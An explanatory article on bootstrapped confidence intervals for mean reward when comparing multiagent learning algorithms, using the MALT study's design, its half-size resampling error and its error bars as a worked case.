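# Bootstrapped confidence intervals for mean reward when learning algorithms are compared across games

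## Mean reward and the experiment behind it

A bootstrapped confidence interval for mean reward is a range around the average score that a learning algorithm earned in an experiment. Its width indicates how much that average might change if the experiment were run again. Such intervals are common in multiagent learning, the study of algorithms that adapt their play while facing other algorithms that may also be adapting. Researchers let each algorithm play many games against many opponents, then average everything it earned to get its mean reward. Two algorithms rarely have exactly the same mean reward, so researchers have to decide whether a gap reflects a difference between the algorithms or chance. Repeating a large experiment a hundred times would help, but it would take a hundred times as much computation. Bootstrapping instead draws new data sets at random from the existing results.

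Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, used the method to compare eleven algorithms on 600 two-player games. Their experiment, the MALT study, is named after the MultiAgent Learning Testbed, the software they wrote for it. The paper is dated November 2008 and went online in January 2014. Its rankings are now out of date, but it describes the design in enough detail for a reader to check the statistics.

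### From a payoff table to a mean

In the simplest kind of game, two players each pick an action at the same moment, and a payoff table fixes what each of them earns for every combination of actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Both players choose between cooperating and defecting, and four numbers describe the outcome: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S and R > (S + T)/2 will do, according to Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, in *Run the GAMUT*, the 2004 paper behind a widely used library of games. With T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0, the table looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

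| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Row player defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A game instance is one specific table of this kind. A game generator produces many instances of one kind, here by drawing four numbers that satisfy the inequalities.

In a repeated game the two players face the same table over and over, and a learning algorithm uses the earlier rounds, or iterations, to choose its next action. One complete play of one game by one algorithm against one opponent is a run. Each run yields one number, the average of the rewards $r_t$ over the iterations that the experimenter records:

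$$\bar r = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{t=1}^{10{,}000} r_t$$

The divisor is the one used in the MALT study. In the game above, a program that always defects averages about 0.6 against an opponent that picks its actions at random and 0.2 against another program that always defects. The program has no single true score, because its reward depends on its opponent. Mean reward is therefore the average of the per-run rewards over all the games, opponents and repetitions in an experiment. The set of opposing algorithms is the opponent pool, and changing it can change an algorithm's mean reward even if the algorithm's code stays the same.

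Theorists had mostly studied properties other than mean reward, such as whether an algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Zawadzki and colleagues regarded those properties as proxies and held that the best algorithm is the one with the highest mean reward. No theorem ranks the algorithms by mean reward, so they ran an experiment.

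### The MALT design

Six of the eleven algorithms are enough to show the range:

- Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each of its own actions and mostly plays the action with the highest estimate, with a shrinking share of random trials. It has no model of the opponent.
- RVσ(t) holds a probability for each action and shifts probability towards the actions that pay better, in steps whose size depends on how its reward compares with the reward at a Nash equilibrium.
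- Fictitious play counts the opponent's past actions, takes the frequencies as the opponent's strategy and plays a best reply to them.
- Determined computes the Nash equilibria of the payoff table, selects the one with the highest reward for itself and plays its part in that equilibrium forever.
- Minimax-Q learns a value for every combination of actions and plays the strategy with the best guaranteed reward.
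- Random gives every action the same probability.

The other algorithms were AWESOME, meta, GIGA-WoLF, GSA and minimax-Q-IDR. Most parameter settings came from the literature, with no attempt to optimise them, so each mean reward is for one particular configuration of an algorithm.

The games came from GAMUT, a library by Nudelman and colleagues, who searched several hundred books and papers for kinds of games considered interesting. They found 122 kinds and wrote 35 generators. Filling a payoff table with uniform random numbers would have been easier, but it would produce a game of any of those kinds with probability zero.

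Zawadzki and colleagues chose thirteen game generators. They mixed twelve of them in equal proportions and drew 100 instances at each of five sizes: 2×2, 4×4, 6×6, 8×8 and 10×10 actions. They drew another 100 instances from the remaining generator, which covers the 85 strategically distinct 2×2 games, for a total of 600. The mixture is lopsided, since this last generator supplies 100 games and each of the others about 42, and a third of all the games are 2×2.

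The experiment used rewards rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1 in every instance, so a difference of 0.1 is a tenth of the payoff range in any game. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2006), an earlier study with the first version of the software, rescaled rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and gave two reasons: games with different natural payoffs become comparable, and algorithms that follow a reward gradient behave more predictably.

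Many of the games treat the row player and the column player differently, so the order of a pairing matters. Eleven algorithms form 11 × 11 = 121 ordered pairings, including each algorithm against a copy of itself. A match is one ordered pairing playing one game instance, so 600 instances give 121 × 600 = 72,600 matches. Each match ran once, for 100,000 iterations. The first 90,000 gave the algorithms time to settle, and only the last 10,000 counted toward the average. The experiment took about a third of a CPU-year and produced 143 gigabytes of data.

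Every match yields two rewards, one for each side of the table, which makes 145,200 rewards in all and 13,200 for each algorithm:

$$11 \text{ opponents} \times 600 \text{ games} \times 2 \text{ player roles} = 13{,}200$$

An algorithm's mean reward is the average of these 13,200 rewards, with equal weight on every opponent and every game instance. An algorithm has only one ordered pairing with itself, so its 1,200 self-play rewards come from 600 matches, each of which gives two rewards.

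Each match was run only once, though the paper acknowledges that understanding a randomised algorithm in an individual match requires several runs. On a fixed budget, ten runs per match would have meant a tenth as many matches. Runs of the same match tend to resemble each other, and an appendix proves that spreading the runs over more matches never makes the estimate of the overall mean less precise. However, a single run per match cannot separate the effect of chance in that run from the effect of the match itself.

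### How unusual the design was

Zawadzki and colleagues tabulated eight earlier experiments. In six, the experimenters were testing their own algorithm: minimax-Q (Littman, 1994), correlated-Q (Greenwald and Hall, 2003), GIGA-WoLF (Bowling, 2004), meta (Powers and Shoham, 2005), RVσ(t) (Banerjee and Peng, 2006) and AWESOME (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007). Another comes from the GAMUT paper. The last comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998). *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* compared learners that track only their own actions with learners that track joint actions, on a few payoff tables with two or three actions per player. Question marks in the table show where the original paper left the setup unclear.

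| Experiment | Algorithms | Generators or kinds of game | Instances of each | Runs | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littman | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100,000 |
| Claus and Boutilier | 2 | 3 | 1–100 | 1–100 | 50–2,500 |
| Greenwald and Hall | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2,500–3,333 | 100,000 |
| Bowling | 2 | 6 | 1 | ? | 1,000,000 |
| Nudelman and colleagues | 3 | 13 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Powers and Shoham | 11 | 21 | ? | ? | 200,000 |
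| Banerjee and Peng | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Conitzer and Sandholm | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Zawadzki and colleagues | 11 | 13 | about 42, or 100 | 1 | 100,000 |

Five of the eight earlier experiments used only one instance of each kind of game. The number of algorithms in an experiment can also overstate their variety. Littman's six algorithms included two versions of minimax-Q and two of Q-learning, and the two versions of each differed only in their training. Four of the eleven algorithms in Powers and Shoham's experiment were baselines with fixed strategies.

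The MALT paper calls its study unprecedented in scale. This is true of its combination of algorithms and games, but not of its number of plays. The GAMUT experiment ran nine ordered pairings of three algorithms ten times each on 1,300 games, all 2×2, for a total of 117,000 plays. The 2006 study by Lipson and Leyton-Brown used 2,400 games but only six algorithms. The MALT study expanded the pool of opponents.

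Some papers still use small sets of games. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) reports results on twelve fixed games with ten random seeds per method and game. Other papers use larger sets. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) supplements 18 games with 1,000 random payoff tables for each combination of player count and action count. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models play 40,412 matches across 50 generated betting games.

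### Standard deviation, standard error and coverage

Suppose each run of an algorithm independently yields a reward of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. The true mean is 0.7. Every run lands 0.3 away from it, so the standard deviation, which measures the spread of single-run rewards around their mean, is 0.3. Adding runs does not shrink the standard deviation, because the rewards of later runs vary just as much.

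Now an experimenter makes four runs and averages them. There are sixteen equally likely sequences of results, and they lead to five possible averages:

| Average of four runs | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences out of 16 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The sampling distribution of the mean describes which averages would turn up, and how often, if the experimenter repeated the whole four-run experiment many times. Its standard deviation is called the standard error. For independent runs, the standard error equals the standard deviation of a single run divided by the square root of the number of runs, so here it is 0.3/√4 = 0.15. With 400 runs it would be 0.015.

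A confidence interval is a range calculated by a rule that should capture the true mean in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The textbook rule takes the observed average plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. The experimenter does not know the true standard deviation and has to estimate it from the same four runs. If the runs score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.55, the estimated standard error is 0.15, and the interval is about 0.26 to 0.84, which contains the true mean of 0.7.

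Sometimes, however, all four runs give the same result. The estimated spread is then zero, and the interval collapses to a single point at 0.4 or 1.0. This happens in two of the sixteen sequences, and the interval contains the true mean in the other fourteen. Its coverage, the share of repetitions in which it contains the true mean, is therefore 87.5%, although it would be reported as a 95% interval.

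Researchers cannot observe coverage in a single real experiment because the true mean is unknown. They check it by simulation, where they set the true values themselves. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) does this in an example with a known 2×2 payoff table and artificial noise. It estimates the payoffs in many simulated data sets, counts how often the nominal 95% intervals contain the true values, and compares the estimated standard errors with the actual spread of the estimates across simulations.

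### What a repeat would redraw

All these definitions depend on imagined repetitions of the experiment, and at least four things might differ from one repetition to the next.

| Source of variation | What a new draw changes | Number in the MALT study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within a run | Random choices of action, exploration | One run per match |
| Game instance | The payoff table, from the same generator | 600 |
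| Game generator | The kind of game | 13 |
| Opponent | The algorithm on the other side | 11 |

Chance within a run comes from a random-number generator, which is controlled by a starting number called the seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that the same seed reproduces the same random choices exactly, so a repeat with the old seeds, games and opponents would involve no new random draws. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that one training algorithm may arrive at quite different bargaining conventions in the same negotiation game when only the seed changes.

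The ranking of two algorithms can reverse from one kind of game to another. In the GAMUT experiment, minimax-Q usually did worse than WoLF, a learner that varies its learning rate, but it dominated WoLF on the Traveler's Dilemma. How well an algorithm does in a given game can also depend on its opponent. In dispersion games, which reward players for choosing different actions, fictitious play against a copy of itself can get stuck in a cycle where both players keep choosing the same action as each other and earn nothing.

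Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, shows how the choice of repeat enters the arithmetic. The experiment has a single agent and no opponents: it tests trained agents on maps of a small grid world, and the maps play the part that games play in a tournament. With $n_s$ training seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ evaluations of each agent on each map, the variance of the mean score (the square of its standard error) is

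$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}\;\left[+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}\right]$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source: differences between trained agents, maps that suit some agents better than others, randomness in the evaluation, and maps that are harder for every agent. The term in brackets applies only to claims about maps beyond those tested.

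Running more seeds does not reduce that last term. Suppose an algorithm's average reward varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 12 games, this variation contributes 0.2/√12, or about 0.058, to the standard error of any estimate about new games, even if each game has a million runs. With 600 independently drawn games, the contribution falls to about 0.008.

Zawadzki and colleagues asked whether their conclusions would survive if they "ran this experiment again", but didn't specify whether the second experiment would use the same 600 games. Other passages suggest it would use new ones. They stated their main results for the "grand distribution", their name for the mixture of all thirteen generators, and their appendix models each run as a randomly drawn match plus a random seed. The appendix also treats the matches as separate draws, although in the experiment 22 of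 an algorithm's rewards share each game and 1,200 share each opponent. New games would be easy to get, since GAMUT can generate another 600. But Zawadzki and colleagues picked the opponents rather than drawing them from a generator, so before repeating the experiment with new opponents, someone would have to decide which other algorithms could have been in the pool.

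## How the bootstrap estimates the sampling distribution of a mean

A standard error describes repetitions of an experiment that nobody has run. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed imitating those repetitions by drawing new samples from the one sample that exists. For an algorithm with n recorded rewards, the procedure has four steps:

1. Pick one of the n rewards at random, write it down and put it back. Do this n times. The n rewards on the list form a resample.
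2. Average the resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are B bootstrapped means.
4. Use the standard deviation of the B means as the standard error. For a 95% interval, sort the means and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The bootstrap must put each reward back before drawing the next, so that some rewards turn up several times in a resample and others not at all. Otherwise, n draws would return the original data in a different order, and every resample would have the same mean.

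Suppose an algorithm earns 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in five independent runs, for a mean of 0.68. One resample might be 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.82. Another might be 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, which averages 0.54. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, so a computer can list them all instead of sampling. Their means range from 0.2 to 1.0, and the percentile interval covers the middle 95% of them, from 0.42 to 0.90.

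### Why resampling works

The recorded rewards are a sample from the population of all rewards the algorithm could earn in runs of this kind. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat, because each run produces one individual and the individuals differ. The researcher has seen only a few of them, so the bootstrap replaces the unknown population with the n observed rewards, giving each a probability of 1/n.

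The bootstrap uses the distribution of the observed rewards in place of the population's, a substitution statisticians call the plug-in principle. Hesterberg (2014) points out in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the textbook standard error already relies on this principle, since it uses the sample's standard deviation in place of the population's. If the observed rewards matched the population exactly, the bootstrapped means would have the right sampling distribution. Real samples match the population only roughly, though larger samples usually match it better.

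The bootstrapped means estimate the spread and shape of the sampling distribution, but not its location. They centre on the sample mean, 0.68, whatever the true mean is. If the algorithm was lucky in its five runs, the resamples draw from the same lucky rewards, so averaging the bootstrapped means can't improve on the original estimate.

### The variance of a bootstrapped mean

For a mean, the spread follows from a short calculation, with no simulation. A single draw takes each value $x_i$ with probability 1/n, so its expected value is the observed mean $\bar x$ and its variance is

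$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The n draws are independent, so the variance of their average is $\hat\sigma^2/n$. The usual sample variance $s^2$ divides the same sum by n − 1 instead of n. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x^*)=\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $\bar x^*$ is the mean of a resample. The usual formula for the squared standard error is $s^2/n$, so the bootstrap standard error is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$.

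In the example, the squared deviations from 0.68 add up to 0.388. Dividing by 4 gives $s^2$ = 0.097 and a usual standard error of √(0.097/5) = 0.139. Dividing by 5 gives $\hat\sigma^2$ = 0.0776 and a bootstrap standard error of 0.125, about 11% less. With 13,200 rewards, the difference would be less than 0.01%. Hesterberg describes a simple remedy for small samples, drawing n − 1 rewards in each resample. The bootstrap variance of the mean is then $\hat\sigma^2/(n-1)$, which equals $s^2/n$.

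The calculation describes the real experiment well only if the original rewards are independent, the population has a finite variance, and there is enough data for the sample to resemble the population. Draws within a resample are always independent, so the formula has no term for dependence between the runs, such as several rewards from the same game. Rewards between 0 and 1 always have a finite variance, because it cannot exceed 0.25. A small sample may not resemble the population, and if it consists of four identical rewards, both the bootstrap interval and the textbook interval shrink to a point.

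### Turning the bootstrapped means into an interval

The textbook interval for a small sample is the t interval. Its half-width is the usual standard error multiplied by a number from Student's t distribution, which is larger than 1.96 to allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread. For five observations the multiplier is 2.776, and the interval is 0.68 ± 0.387, or 0.29 to 1.07. The upper end is impossible because rewards run from 0 to 1. The percentile interval always stays within that range because every bootstrapped mean is an average of rewards that the algorithm earned.

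The percentile interval stays in range, but it is too narrow. It is 0.48 wide, compared with 0.77 for the t interval, and most of that difference is error in the percentile interval. Hesterberg attributes this error to two causes. The bootstrap standard error is too small by the factor just derived, and the percentiles correspond roughly to a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.776. For five observations, the two causes together predict a percentile interval 63% as wide as the t interval, close to the 62% seen here.

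Several other intervals use the same resamples. In the table, $q$ with a subscript is a percentile of the 3,125 bootstrapped means.

| Interval | Rule | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | $\bar x \pm 2.776\, s/\sqrt n$ | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Percentile | $q_{2.5}$ to $q_{97.5}$ | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Expanded percentile | about $q_{0.1}$ to $q_{99.9}$ | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Basic | $2\bar x-q_{97.5}$ to $2\bar x-q_{2.5}$ | 0.46 | 0.94 |
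| BCa | $q_{1.9}$ to $q_{96.9}$ | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Bootstrap-t | $\bar x-4.08\, s/\sqrt n$ to $\bar x+2.04\, s/\sqrt n$ | 0.11 | 0.96 |

Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval corrects the narrowness by moving the percentiles outward until the interval would match the t interval on normally distributed data. In the example, it's nearly as wide as the t interval but stays below 1. It doesn't correct further for skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution.

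The five rewards are skewed, with 0.2 much further below the mean than 1.0 is above it. Hesterberg argues that when a population has a long low tail, the interval should reach further towards that tail, because a small sample may easily contain too few results from it and so overstate the mean and understate the spread. The percentile interval does this to some extent, extending 0.26 below the mean and 0.22 above it. In large samples, it has about a third of the asymmetry it needs.

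The basic interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, is the mirror image of the percentile interval, extending 0.22 below the mean and 0.26 above. It uses the differences between the bootstrapped means and the observed mean as a stand-in for the difference between the observed mean and the true one, and solving for the true mean reverses the percentiles. This reasoning sounds better than the percentile interval's, but it wrongly assumes that the size and shape of the error don't depend on the true value. The reversal corrects a statistic that is off by a constant amount on average, but a sample mean has no such bias. For skewed data, the reversal puts the longer arm on the wrong side. It can also push the interval out of range, as with the rewards 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, where the basic interval runs from 0.6 to 1.2. Efron noticed the problem in 1979, when the same reasoning applied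 to a median gave the mirror image of the standard interval.

BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated", and Efron introduced it in 1987. It still reads its ends off the bootstrapped means, but it chooses different percentiles. One adjustment depends on the share of bootstrapped means at or below the observed mean, which is 51.6% in the example. The other, the acceleration, estimates how the standard error changes as the true mean changes. Software usually computes it by leaving out one observation at a time. The result corrects for skewness and stays within the range of the data, at the price of a harder calculation. It does nothing about narrowness, so on five rewards it is barely wider than the percentile interval. (With so few rewards the ends also depend on how a program counts resamples that tie with the observed mean.)

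The bootstrap-t interval replaces the multipliers from Student's table with multipliers from the data. Each resample yields its own mean and its own standard deviation $s^*$, and from them the ratio

$$t^*=\frac{\bar x^*-\bar x}{s^*/\sqrt n}$$

The resample 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 has a mean of 0.88, well above 0.68, and a standard error of only 0.049 because its rewards lie close together. Its ratio is therefore 4.08, which means that a researcher who had seen only those five rewards would have needed to go 4.08 standard errors below their mean to reach 0.68. This ratio is the 97.5th percentile of all the ratios, so it sets the lower end of the interval, while the 2.5th percentile, −2.04, sets the upper end.

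This method corrects for both skewness and uncertainty in the spread, but it needs a separate standard error for every resample. That takes one more line of code for a mean, but a statistic without a standard error formula can require a second round of bootstrapping inside each resample. The method can also be unstable in tiny samples. Here, five of the 3,125 resamples repeat one reward five times, so their standard error is zero and the ratio has no finite value. The interval can also extend outside the range from 0 to 1, although it doesn't in this case.

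Hesterberg measured how many observations each interval needs from a strongly skewed population (an exponential distribution) to miss the true mean on each side between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%. The bootstrap-t interval needed 101 observations, the percentile interval 2,383, the ordinary t interval 4,815 and the basic interval more than 8,000. Most experiments with learning algorithms have far fewer than 2,383 independent results, so the choice of interval can matter. It matters little at the scale of the MALT study. Zawadzki and colleagues report a skewness of −0.72 for Q-learning's rewards, against 2 for the exponential distribution. With 13,200 independent rewards, correcting for this skewness would move the ends of the interval by about a hundredth of a standard error.

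### More resamples are not more data

In a bootstrap, all the information about the algorithm comes from the n observed rewards. Increasing the number of resamples, B, only reduces the simulation noise in what is calculated from those rewards. Listing all 3,125 sequences in the example removed that noise entirely, and the standard error was still 0.125. Ten million random resamples would give the same answer, because they would contain no new runs or games.

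When B, the number of resamples, is too small, two people who analyse the same data get noticeably different intervals. Computing was once expensive enough to justify accepting this. Efron reported in 1979 that 100 resamples, for a problem with two groups of 20 observations, cost about 40 cents on a Stanford mainframe. According to Hesterberg, the advice in 1993 was still that 200 resamples, or even 25, were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval.

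Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and derives a stricter figure of 15,000. The lower end of a 95% percentile interval should have 2.5% of the ideal bootstrap distribution below it. With $B$ random resamples, the actual share varies with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.025\times0.975/B}$. To keep that share between 2.25% and 2.75% with 95% probability, 1.96 standard deviations must be no more than 0.25 percentage points, which requires $B$ to be about 15,000.

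Zawadzki and colleagues used about 2,500 resamples. By the same formula, the share below their lower ends would usually fall between 1.9% and 3.1%, which moves each end by roughly 5% of its distance from the mean. This error is small and would be easy to remove today. A small B doesn't systematically make intervals too narrow. Hesterberg compares using a small B to flipping a coin to choose between a 94% interval and a 96% one, because the coverage is right on average but the ends move for reasons unrelated to the data.

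### Resamples half the size of the data

The MALT study also departed from Efron's recipe by drawing only 6,600 rewards, with replacement, for each resample, although each algorithm had 13,200. Zawadzki and colleagues chose this size to make the resamples diverse, and chose the number of resamples to make the distribution of means fairly smooth. They took the middle 95% of the means as the interval and do not mention any rescaling.

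The size of the resample matters because the variance of a bootstrapped mean depends on it. With m draws from n rewards, the variance is $\hat\sigma^2/m$. Compared with a full-size resample, the standard error grows by

$$\frac{\hat\sigma/\sqrt m}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt n}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{13{,}200}{6{,}600}}=\sqrt2\approx1.41$$

Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. Full-size resamples give a 95% interval of about ±0.0051 around the mean, and half-size resamples give ±0.0072. The wider interval shows how much the mean would vary if the experiment had half as many runs. Hesterberg recommends changing the resample size to answer this kind of question, but warns against reporting the result as a confidence interval for the existing data.

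The error in the MALT study makes the interval √2 times too wide. If all 13,200 rewards were independent, the interval would contain the true mean about 99.4% of the time instead of 95%. But the extra width is unrelated to any dependence between the rewards, so we can't rely on it to compensate for that dependence.

The resamples did not need to be smaller to be diverse. A full-size resample of 13,200 rewards already leaves out about 37% of the originals, a different 37% each time. Halving the size raises that share to about 61% and makes the resampled means more spread out, which distorts the estimated sampling distribution.

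Rescaling fixes the problem. Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, analyse the m-out-of-n bootstrap, a general method that draws m observations and rescales the result. For a mean, it uses the distribution of $\sqrt m(\bar x^*-\bar x)$ to approximate that of $\sqrt n(\bar x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the true mean. This means multiplying each bootstrapped mean's distance from the observed mean by $\sqrt{m/n}$. For the MALT intervals the factor is 1/√2, which brings ±0.0072 back to ±0.0051. The correction can be applied directly to the published ends of an interval, without rerunning the bootstrap.

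Zawadzki and colleagues could also have avoided the problem by drawing their half-samples without replacement. This reduces the variance, because the mean of a sample that includes half the data can't be as far from the mean of the whole. Bickel and colleagues give the factor by which the variance is multiplied as 1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1). When m is exactly n/2, the variance of the half-sample mean is $s^2/n$, the square of the usual standard error, so no rescaling is needed.

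Small resamples are appropriate for some problems where the ordinary bootstrap fails, such as estimating the highest reward an algorithm could ever earn. In the five-reward example, 67% of full-size resamples contain the 1.0, so 67% of the bootstrapped maxima are exactly 1.0. This share stays above 63% however many rewards there are. If rewards vary continuously, the maxima from real repetitions of the experiment would not pile up at a single value.

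Bickel and colleagues simulated the corresponding problem for a minimum, with a bound meant to hold 90% of the time. Full-size resamples gave 75% coverage for samples of 50, 100 and 400 observations. Smaller resamples of 30, 40 and 80 observations, respectively, raised coverage to 78%, 82% and 86%. The ordinary bootstrap also fails for means of populations with infinite variance and for some statistics with a sharp corner, such as the absolute difference between two algorithms' mean rewards when the true means are equal.

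Mean reward on a scale from 0 to 1 has none of these problems, so smaller resamples don't improve the estimate of its sampling distribution. Even after rescaling, they make it slightly less accurate, because the distribution keeps the skewness of a mean of m rewards, which is greater than that of a mean of n. The difference is negligible with 6,600 rewards per resample, but it might not be with a few dozen.

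## One-standard-deviation bars and bootstrapped intervals

Zawadzki and colleagues plotted each algorithm's mean reward in a bar chart, with one standard deviation on either side. Q-learning has the highest mean, 0.714, followed by RVσ(t) with 0.710. All the other algorithms have means within one standard deviation of Q-learning's, even random, which averages 0.480. They also plotted bootstrapped 95% intervals for the means. The intervals for Q-learning and RVσ(t) overlap each other but lie entirely above those of the other nine algorithms.

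The bootstrapped intervals clearly separate Q-learning from random, although a reader who saw only the bar chart might conclude that the results were too noisy to do so. The bar chart is still correct, because its bars show how much single runs vary, whereas the intervals show how precisely 13,200 runs determine the mean.

### How much wider the bar is

The bar extends one standard deviation, $s$, on each side of the mean, and an ordinary 95% interval from n independent runs extends $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$. Dividing one half-width by the other removes $s$, so the ratio is the same for every algorithm:

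$$\frac{s}{1.96\,s/\sqrt n}=\frac{\sqrt{13{,}200}}{1.96}\approx\frac{115}{1.96}\approx 59$$

The MALT intervals are √2 times too wide because of the half-size resamples, which lowers the ratio to about 41.

The paper plots the standard deviations without printing their values, but its other results put limits on Q-learning's. Random's mean is 0.234 below Q-learning's and still within one standard deviation of it, so Q-learning's standard deviation must be at least 0.234. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the square of a reward is never larger than the reward itself. The average of the squares therefore can't exceed the mean μ, and the variance can't exceed μ − μ². For Q-learning this is 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.204, which makes the standard deviation at most 0.452.

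The table shows the half-widths at both limits and at 0.3, a plausible value in between.

| Half-width for Q-learning | If s = 0.234 | If s = 0.3 | If s = 0.452 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-standard-deviation bar | 0.234 | 0.300 | 0.452 |
| Ordinary 95% interval | 0.0040 | 0.0051 | 0.0077 |
| MALT interval (half-size resamples) | 0.0056 | 0.0072 | 0.0109 |

Even the narrowest interval in the table is as wide on each side as the gap of 0.004 between Q-learning and RVσ(t), so these two intervals were bound to overlap. Random is a different matter. Its MALT interval can extend at most 0.012 on each side, and Q-learning's at most 0.011. Together that is about a tenth of the 0.234 between their means. (All these widths treat the 13,200 rewards as independent.)

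If a chart's reward axis were 10 centimetres long, Q-learning's bar would measure at least 4.7 centimetres from end to end. Its MALT interval would measure one or two millimetres, and the gap between the top two algorithms would be less than half a millimetre.

With four runs, 1.96 standard errors equal 0.98 standard deviations, so the one-standard-deviation bar and the interval have nearly the same half-width. The difference between them grows with more runs.

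### Single runs and long-run averages

In *Error bars in experimental biology*, Cumming, Fidler and Vaux call error bars descriptive if they show the spread of the data and inferential if they support conclusions about a population. Researchers who want to know which algorithm has the higher mean reward need inferential bars. Someone who will run an algorithm once, in one game, also needs to know the spread.

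As a rough approximation, suppose the rewards of Q-learning, RVσ(t) and random were all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. (They can't be exactly normal, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.) A randomly chosen run of Q-learning would then beat a randomly chosen run of RVσ(t) 50.4% of the time and one of random about 71% of the time. Random would win more than a quarter of its comparisons with Q-learning, even though the experiment leaves no real doubt that Q-learning has the higher mean.

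The MALT bars combine differences between games, differences between opponents and chance within runs, so a wide bar doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm is erratic. Even the algorithm determined, which never adapts, earns different rewards as the payoff table and the opponent change. Patterson and colleagues think reporting only the mean can be sensible when most of the variability comes from a highly random environment, but not when every individual agent has to behave reasonably.

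### What the bar leaves out

A mean and a standard deviation describe a normal distribution completely, but they can misrepresent other shapes. Consider two invented algorithms:

- Algorithm A earns 0.8 in 90% of its runs and nothing in the other 10%.
- Algorithm B earns 0.48 in half of its runs and 0.96 in the other half.

Algorithms A and B both have a mean reward of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so their one-standard-deviation bars are identical, from 0.48 to 0.96. With 13,200 independent runs each, their bootstrapped 95% intervals for the mean would also be practically identical, at about ±0.004. But A fails completely in one run out of ten, while B never earns less than 0.48.

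Skewness is one measure of the difference. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation:

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^3}{\hat\sigma^3}$$

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large deviations much more weight, so a long tail of low rewards makes the result negative. B is symmetric and has a skewness of 0, while A has a skewness of −2.67. In the MALT study, every algorithm except random had negative skewness. Q-learning's was the most negative, at −0.720. (If all its rewards had been 0 or 1, as the upper limit of 0.452 requires, its skewness would have been −0.95, so its true standard deviation must be lower.)

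Skewness describes the shape of a distribution, not its level, so subtracting 0.2 from every reward would leave the skewness unchanged. The strong negative skewness is therefore not a point in Q-learning's favour, although Zawadzki and colleagues took it as one because it suggested that more runs had high rewards than low ones. By the same standard, A's complete failures would make it better than B.

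A symmetric bar around a skewed distribution can also extend beyond the range of possible rewards. Q-learning's bar passes the maximum of 1 if its standard deviation is greater than 0.286, which the limits above allow but don't require. AWESOME's bar is certain to pass 1 in the MALT data for dispersion games, where AWESOME earned exactly 1 in 84.6% of its runs. If the other 15.4% fall short of 1 by an average of d, the mean is 0.154d below 1. The standard deviation is at least √(0.846 × 0.154) × d, or 0.361d, so the top of the bar is above 1 whatever d is. The same happens whenever more than half of the runs, but not all of them, earn the maximum.

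### Quantiles and tolerance intervals

Quantiles avoid this problem because they come from the rewards themselves. The 5th percentile, which 95% of runs reach or exceed, is 0 for A and 0.48 for B. A chart that marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles can therefore show a difference between two algorithms that have identical one-standard-deviation bars.

The MALT paper plots mean regret with the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the runs. Regret is the gap between an algorithm's reward and what the best fixed action would have earned. Q-learning had zero regret in 89.5% of its runs, so both ends of its interquartile range are zero, and its mean regret, 0.008, lies outside the range. The range correctly shows that a typical run had no regret, but only the mean reflects the 10.4% of runs that had some.

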